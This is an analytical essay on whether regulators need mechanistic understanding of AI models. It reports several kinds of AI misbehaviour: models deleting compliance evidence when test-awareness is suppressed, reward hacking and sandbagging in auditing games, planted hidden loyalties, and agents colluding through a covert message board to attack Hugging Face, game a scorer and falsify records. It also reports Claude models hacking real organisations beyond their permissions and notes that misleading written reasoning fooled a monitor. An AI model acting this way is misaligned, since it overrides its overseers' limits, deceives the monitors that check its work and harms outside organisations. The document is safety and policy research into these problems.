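Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the cause was a change to code "upstream" of the bot, independent of the underlying language model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the change had brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The new code ran for 16 hours.

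If this is right, the weights did not change when Grok's behaviour did. Researchers could have examined the model thoroughly before release and still not known that someone would later give it these instructions.

The weights may still have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and thinks Grok's training probably played a role. Another model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. Outsiders cannot easily judge this because xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, as The Decoder notes. xAI's first response, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), mentioned training and updating the model.

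Most large models can probably represent a hateful character, because they learn from novels, history books and internet arguments. An auditor who blocked the release of every model with a feature like OpenAI's toxic persona would therefore pass hardly any models. A better test would measure how easily instructions activate the feature, but the auditor would have to try instructions like the ones that caused the failure, and could then read Grok's replies instead of examining its features.

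Monitoring Grok's activations while it was running would have had a better chance of catching the failure. In the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, OpenAI found that the misaligned persona feature was most active when jailbreaks asked the model to play an abnormal character. A monitor for a similar feature in Grok might have raised an alarm within minutes. But Grok's posts were openly antisemitic, so a filter that read them could have caught them too. xAI soon said it had started blocking hate speech before Grok posted it. This failure is a good reason to retest a chatbot whenever its instructions change and to check its output, but a weak reason to require mechanistic understanding.

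### Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its suspicions

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic examined its internals to find out whether it would behave as well if it didn't suspect it was being tested. In 100 artificial scenarios that gave it an opportunity to do something wrong, the model never did, but more than 80 per cent of the time it said it thought it was in a test, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

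They found directions in the model's activations associated with evaluation awareness, partly by comparing pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair described an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI having a real conversation with a user. They then pushed the activations away from each direction while the model worked through the scenarios.

In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan was about to expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. It normally refused, but it deleted the files when the researchers suppressed the internal direction associated with testing. Across the 100 scenarios, suppressing the most effective directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8 or 9 per cent, while for most directions the rate stayed between zero and 5 per cent.

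Any strong disturbance might make a model act strangely, so the researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen features by the same amount. None of these produced a misaligned action. This is good evidence that suspicion was keeping the rate of misaligned actions down, although Anthropic could not rule out that the suppression had also weakened the model's reasoning. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers tried several directions, and picking the highest result tends to exaggerate the effect. Even without this bias, the 95 per cent confidence interval for eight cases in 100 runs from about 4 to 15 per cent. The effect also varied between tests. The rate rose from zero to a few per cent on a set about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero on a set about financial crime.

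Anthropic released the model, noting that even the highest rate was below that of the model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the same 100 scenarios with nothing suppressed. Chance could easily explain a difference between 9 and 11 per cent. The comparison on research sabotage is more convincing, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40 per cent of those cases. The new model was therefore probably an improvement, as Anthropic claimed, but that does not show it was safe enough.

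Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Without access to the activations, Apollo had no comparable way to measure how much difference this made.

Anthropic has continued to find the same pattern in newer models. In 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far only modestly affected the model's behaviour.

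### Reading Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers who studied Sonnet 4.5 knew what they were looking for. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it also had natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations without anyone having to choose a concept first.

One copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, describes the activations at a single token, and another, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild them from that description alone. Training brings the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure their success by the fraction of variance explained:

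1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

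This score does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could develop a private code that people misread as English. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text the model was reading. General themes are more reliable, especially when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

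One of the method's successes involved a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for a particular kind of error in the training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. The method helped them find the cause, but they already knew about the fault from the model's answers.

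It also helped them interpret behaviour that looked dishonest. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the calculator's result. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only as the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to mislead anyone.

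The autoencoders also revealed evaluation awareness that the model had not voiced. In a simulated office, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not blackmail him. In one transcript it gave no hint that it doubted the situation, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

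Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for internal signs that a model suspected it was being tested. They found them in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for ten of the 16 sets of tests they examined, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, Anthropic found these signs on 26 per cent of the problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations on its Claude.ai service. Rewriting the test prompts to make them more realistic generally reduced the signs, which is what we would expect if the signs reflected real suspicion.

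These percentages do not measure how strongly the model believed it was in a test, and the method can miss suspicion altogether. On the blackmail test, the autoencoders detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The researchers read only 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript. If a suspicious thought is detectable at 20 tokens in an answer of 5,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 20/5,000)^50, or about 18 per cent. Reading every token would solve this problem, but the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each one it reads, so covering more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript is impractical.

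### The game with a hidden objective

Nobody could know how many faults the researchers missed in the Opus 4.6 audit, but planting a known fault in a model makes it possible to check whether an audit finds it. In early 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective: getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They gave it invented documents, based on a fictional University of Oxford study, about 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases while concealing its reasons.

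Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This is good evidence that auditors need more than chat access, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, it doesn't show whether they needed the weights.

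The training data seem to have mattered more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at this task depended crucially on access to them. A sparse autoencoder helped automated auditors only when it had been trained on the invented documents, so it may have worked partly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. Developers can also search their training data in a real audit, but there may be no document that explains a real fault.

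Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the experiment in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective. Making the original model write the user's next message had exposed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant had done so in 11.4 per cent. Both methods failed on the Llama model.

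The researchers then looked at the 20 features that were most active as the assistant began to answer. One of them was also active when the model exploited its biases, for example by recommending a film or adding unnecessary decimal places. This suggests that a single mechanism linked the odd behaviours. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew the hidden objective when they recognised the feature's importance. They are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not know the objective.

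AI auditors have since had some success without the training data by using natural language autoencoders. When Anthropic gave them the original model, they found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoders and in less than 3 per cent without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. Some of the descriptions named the fictional Oxford study, although the autoencoders' training text did not include it.

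If each attempt had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding the objective at least once. But the attempts would not be independent, because they would all use the same autoencoder. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a later layer of the same model, its output did not mention reward models. The developer would also have to work out which of the 20 reports to believe, since only about three would be correct.

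AI auditors that could search the collection containing the invented documents did well by searching alone, and the autoencoders added nothing. Auditors with access to all the training data did worse than those with only this collection, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

### Faults that nobody planted

The way researchers plant a fault affects how easily others can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model with different tools and submitted ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough to succeed.

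| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many different openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many fragments of text for the model to complete | 58.0% |

The three best tools did not examine activations. Internal tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the auditor's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from demonstrations. GPT-4o became sycophantic because training rewarded certain answers, which is closer to learning from demonstrations than from documents about sycophancy. Results from document-trained models, including the one in the hidden-objective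 game, may therefore make natural faults look easier to find than they are.

The benchmark leaves open how useful internal tools can be. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use the evidence from its tools well. They also did not test natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic described three months later. But allowing ten guesses per audit was generous, because a developer given ten possible faults, only one of them real, would still have to investigate all ten.

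False alarms can also make an audit dangerous. *Auditing games for sandbagging* describes a game in which some models were harmless and others were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide what they could do. The auditors spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception. They were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. They gave only a 25 per cent chance to one that really was, and called it "the only model that should be deployed". A regulator who relied on this audit would have blocked the three harmless models and approved one that was sandbagging.

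Anthropic did better in a test of the methods it uses before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. This result is reassuring about open sabotage, but it is weak evidence about whether the methods would catch a model that conceals its aims. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. An audit that wrongly flagged 70 per cent of harmless models would still pass both about 9 per cent of the time.

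### From a warning to a decision

In all of these games, the auditors knew that some of the models might have a planted fault. Before a real release, auditors may not know whether the model has a serious fault, and the developer has a commercial reason to doubt any warning. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 although both could recognise tests. Anthropic's decisions may have been reasonable, since a model that recognises a test does not necessarily plan to misbehave outside one, but they show that looking inside a model does not by itself prevent its release.

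OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unwanted personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them perfectly. A legal requirement could go further by specifying in advance which internal findings would stop a release. If a regulator had refused any model whose rate of misaligned actions exceeded 5 per cent when researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 would have failed on the 100 artificial scenarios. Its predecessor misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them without any suppression, but it would have stayed on sale unless the rule also covered existing models.

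Such a rule would also give developers a reason not to run the experiment. Anthropic chose to suppress Sonnet 4.5's suspicions and to publish an unflattering result. If that result could have blocked the release, a less careful company might have tried only the directions that had no effect. The regulator would therefore need to specify the experiments or have someone outside the company choose them.

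## Whether understanding the weights is enough for agent systems

According to xAI, Grok began praising Hitler after a change to its instructions, not to its weights. Other parts of an agent system can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Such a system consists of a model and the tools, memory, permissions, instructions and other models through which it acts. Someone who fully understood the weights could predict how the model would respond to any text, but would still have to find out what text it will receive and what the rest of the system will do with its response.

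### What surrounds the weights

By itself, a model only produces text. In an agent system, ordinary software runs the tool calls in that text, such as a search of a company's email, and adds the results to the model's next input. This may happen thousands of times in a single task.

The other parts of the system can make the same model harmless or harmful:

- Instructions set the task and its limits. When a task turns out to be impossible, a model may stop if its instructions allow it to give up, and look for a way to cheat if they don't.
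- Tools turn words into actions. A user can ignore a wrong command in a chat window, but the same command may delete a customer's records if the model can run it.
- Permissions limit the damage. An agent that can only read a database cannot erase it.
- Memory carries information from one session to the next, including mistakes and other people's lies.
- Other agents can share information, assign work and check results, but they can also spread a bad idea.

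### Paying a bill

Suppose a furniture company asks an agent to pay this month's suppliers. The agent can read the company's email, keep notes and send payments, and its instructions let it pay bills of up to £5,000 without asking a person. A second agent must approve each payment.

The agent opens a bill for £4,800 that appears to come from the timber supplier. The account number differs from the one the company used last month, but the agent has a note that the supplier has changed banks, which it wrote two weeks earlier after reading an email from a fraudster. The agent requests the payment. The second agent checks that the amount matches an order and is below the limit, then approves it, and the company loses the money.

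The table marks what an inspection of the weights could have predicted, assuming much better tools than anyone has now.

| Part | What it contributed | What the weights could have shown | What they could not have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Allowed payments of up to £5,000 | Whether the model usually keeps to such limits | Where the company would set the limit |
| Email | Delivered the fraudster's message | Whether the model tends to trust unverified messages | That this message would arrive |
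| Memory | Made a claim look like a fact | Whether the model notes where its information came from | What the notes would contain two weeks later |
| Permissions | Let the money leave at once | Whether the model takes more care over irreversible actions | That nobody could recall the payment |
| Second agent | Checked the amount but not the account | How readily its model accepts another agent's request | That nobody had told it to check the account |

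If the company had required a person to phone the supplier before any account change, the same two models would have done no harm.

### Accidents without a broken part

Neither agent malfunctioned. The one that paid the bill relied on its notes, and the one that approved it checked what the company had told it to check. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen this way, through interactions among parts that each work as designed.

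One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. The probable cause was that sensors in the legs produced brief false signals as the legs unfolded, which engineers knew was normal. The software followed its requirements, treated these signals as evidence of landing, and shut down the engines too early. Someone who inspected only the software would have found that it met its requirements. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, and that engineers should ask which limits the system must enforce and whether it enforces them.

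Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion about AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file, is often just an ordinary email. The harm is in the link or file, which may never appear in the model's input, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Inspecting the weights would not help, because what makes the email harmful is outside the model. They think most defences against misuse should be outside it too, for example in email filters.

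Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them.

The argument is weaker for agents in one respect, because they often have more context than a chatbot. If one agent writes the email, builds the fake website and sends the link, the whole plan is in its context, and its developer could train it to refuse. But the argument still holds when a user gives each piece of the work to a separate agent.

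### How isolated agents became a group

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without open internet access.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found they could leave messages for one another through a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

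Many of the agents had been attempting impossible tasks. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They were trying to get round this check, which OpenAI was not running.

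The number of agents also mattered. As an illustration, if one agent in 10,000 would think of setting up a message board, a trial with 100 agents would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such an agent, while a run with 30,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance. Once one agent has set up the board, the others only have to find it. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Testing one agent alone would not have shown how it would respond to hundreds of others.

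OpenAI's set-up therefore contributed to the problem by giving agents impossible tasks, using a shared service that did not keep them apart, and running them for very long periods without the safeguards that customers' agents have. Staff decisions also contributed. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to agents using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI closed some of the routes after an outage in early July and resumed testing on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day.

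But the main model had faults of its own, so this was not purely an accident of the kind Leveson describes. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for probing its surroundings. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly to help the others. *Brief independent investigation* also mentions an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

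The investigators learned all this without examining activations. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents using that model had joined the attack. OpenAI's own review relied on written reasoning, actions and outputs.

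Activations might have helped to explain why agents accepted orders from strangers, a question the investigators left open. They were probably unnecessary for detecting the attack, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI says the monitor it now runs on written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but a regulator could require developers to keep a secure copy for investigators. With that copy and the text the model received, investigators could largely reproduce the activations afterwards.

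### Four hacking exercises on the real internet

Anthropic examined its models' internals after some of its own incidents. Between July and September 2026, it disclosed four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had given the models hacking exercises in an environment run by an outside company, Irregular, and had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

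Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. But each also involved a fault in the model.

| Model | What else was wrong with the set-up | What the model did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mixed simulated and real systems | Explained away strong evidence that some systems were real |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down before it had finished | Interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue |
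| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Knew the company was real but did not check whether it had permission |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for abandoning the task did not work | Hardly considered that it might be harming outsiders |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time, they judged 79 per cent to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of the results.

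Whether the model continued also depended on what it had recently read. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident and added a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. Testing the model on short tasks could therefore have given misleadingly good results.

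Memory also affected the model's answers, even though its weights stayed the same. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had settled on its plan, it said yes about 88 per cent of the time. That share later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40 per cent after software condensed the long record of the model's work into a shorter one.

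Anthropic used two interpretability tools to check whether Mythos 5 had unstated doubts when it called its environment simulated. The first, a natural language autoencoder, describes the model's activations in words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to its environment as simulated, this description suggested that the environment was real, although the model expressed no doubt in the nearby text. The second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control text.

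This difference is small, and the autoencoder sometimes invents details. Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was making excuses when it answered questions about its conduct, and found stable signs in 4 per cent of the answers that denied any harm. But a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might refer only to the argument the model was writing. Anthropic calls the findings about Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. Its evidence about the internal research model was weak, and it reports no comparable finding for Opus 4.7. It has not yet investigated the Opus 4.6 case in the same depth.

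Examining the model's internals therefore added some reason to doubt that Mythos 5 was sincere, but most of the evidence came from the behavioural experiments. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than interpretability results, because its researchers have less experience interpreting the latter.

### Why the model still mattered

One could accept all of this and still argue that the models' dispositions mattered. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. The experiments that followed the 2026 incidents support this view, because developers could change either the model or the system while keeping the other the same.

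Changes to the system around the model had large effects on its behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level when it had the instructions and software that customers use. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of cases. This fell to 23 per cent when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the user gave a firmer prohibition. The internal research model always gave up within four turns of losing its target if its instructions let it do so without penalty.

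But changing the model had large effects too. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit loopholes did so in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic is unsure how realistic the simulated hacking exercise was, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct. Even so, such large differences on the same tests are good evidence that the models differed.

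In a similar case, the July test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, the model did not need a faulty connection because UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

Developers therefore need to understand their models' dispositions, but this does not show that they need mechanistic understanding, because all these comparisons were behavioural. Anthropic also used a behavioural comparison to find a likely contributor to Mythos 5's faults. It had trained two versions of the model, and only one practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the version without this training much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now calls leaving out the training a mistake.

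The best argument for mechanistic understanding is that Anthropic's checks before release did not show how serious these faults were. Nobody had tested an exercise that mixed real and simulated systems and had no permitted solution. If researchers could find recklessness by examining the weights, which no current tool can do reliably, they would not have to think of the right situation first.

### Reading activations while an agent works

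Activations depend on both the weights and everything the system has given the model to read. In the payment example, a monitor could check the activations just before the payment was sent. If they suggested that the model represented the new account number as suspect, the system could hold the payment for a person to review, even if the model had written nothing to indicate this.

Anthropic's incidents show why written reasoning might not be enough. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Hiding the misleading text was enough in this case. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that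 model had not written about the harm it was causing. Activations could give a monitor further evidence when it is unclear how far to trust what a model writes.

Anthropic also ran probe classifiers for dangerous hacking on the actions from three of the incidents. The classifiers flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model reached the internet. However, Anthropic does not use its hacking classifiers in these exercises, because they flag so much of the work. A probe may detect hacking accurately without detecting whether anyone has authorised it. The monitor also needs information about which systems the agent has permission to enter to separate a legitimate exercise from an attack.

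The amount of computation needed depends on the method. A simple probe might multiply each of 10,000 activations by a number and add up the results, which takes about 20,000 operations per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 200 billion operations, so the probe increases the computation by about one part in ten million.

Turning activations into readable text takes far more computation. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens of description for each token it examines, so it would have to write 2.5 billion tokens for a run of 5 million. Even if it examined only one token in 1,000, it would write 2.5 million, half as many as the run itself. A developer could layer the two methods, as Nanda suggests, and use the autoencoder only for suspicious cases or irreversible actions. Anthropic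 does not yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Monitoring activations has other drawbacks besides the computing it requires. Only whoever runs the model can record its activations, so if the furniture company rented the model, it would have to rely on the developer to record them. It would also have to tell the developer which payments it had authorised. And a monitor that examines one agent at a time might miss a plan that 700 agents have divided among themselves, because each agent's part could look harmless.

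### What a requirement would have to cover

A requirement to understand agents would have to cover both the model and the system, but it could not treat every new configuration as a new product. Twenty optional tools can be combined in 2²⁰ ways, which is more than a million, and differences in instructions add further configurations.

A developer could examine the model for dispositions that matter in many systems, such as whether it discounts evidence that it is causing real harm, how it behaves when a task is impossible, and whether it obeys agents it has no reason to trust. The developer would need to examine long runs as well as short prompts, and repeat the examination when the weights changed.

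A regulator could approve the system for a range of conditions, much as EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which an aircraft's AI will operate. The range for the payment agent might be two agents, £5,000 per payment and no change of account without a telephone call. The company could reword the instructions or add a calculator without asking again, but it would need a new review before it raised the payment limit, gave the agent access to other organisations' systems, let it keep new kinds of memory or connected it to more agents. Much of this review would not require interpretability, since an engineer can test whether the payment software enforces a limit without knowing anything about the model.

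The developer would be responsible for the evidence about the weights, and the company using the agent would be responsible for the tools and permissions it chose. OpenAI and Anthropic would have been responsible for both in the 2026 incidents, which happened during testing.

Approval in advance would also not be enough if agents could change the system while it was running. OpenAI set up its test for isolated agents, but within days hundreds of them were sharing tools, assigning one another work and using the internet. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small tests. The operator would therefore need records that the agents could not alter, and a way to stop the agents as soon as the system went outside the approved range.
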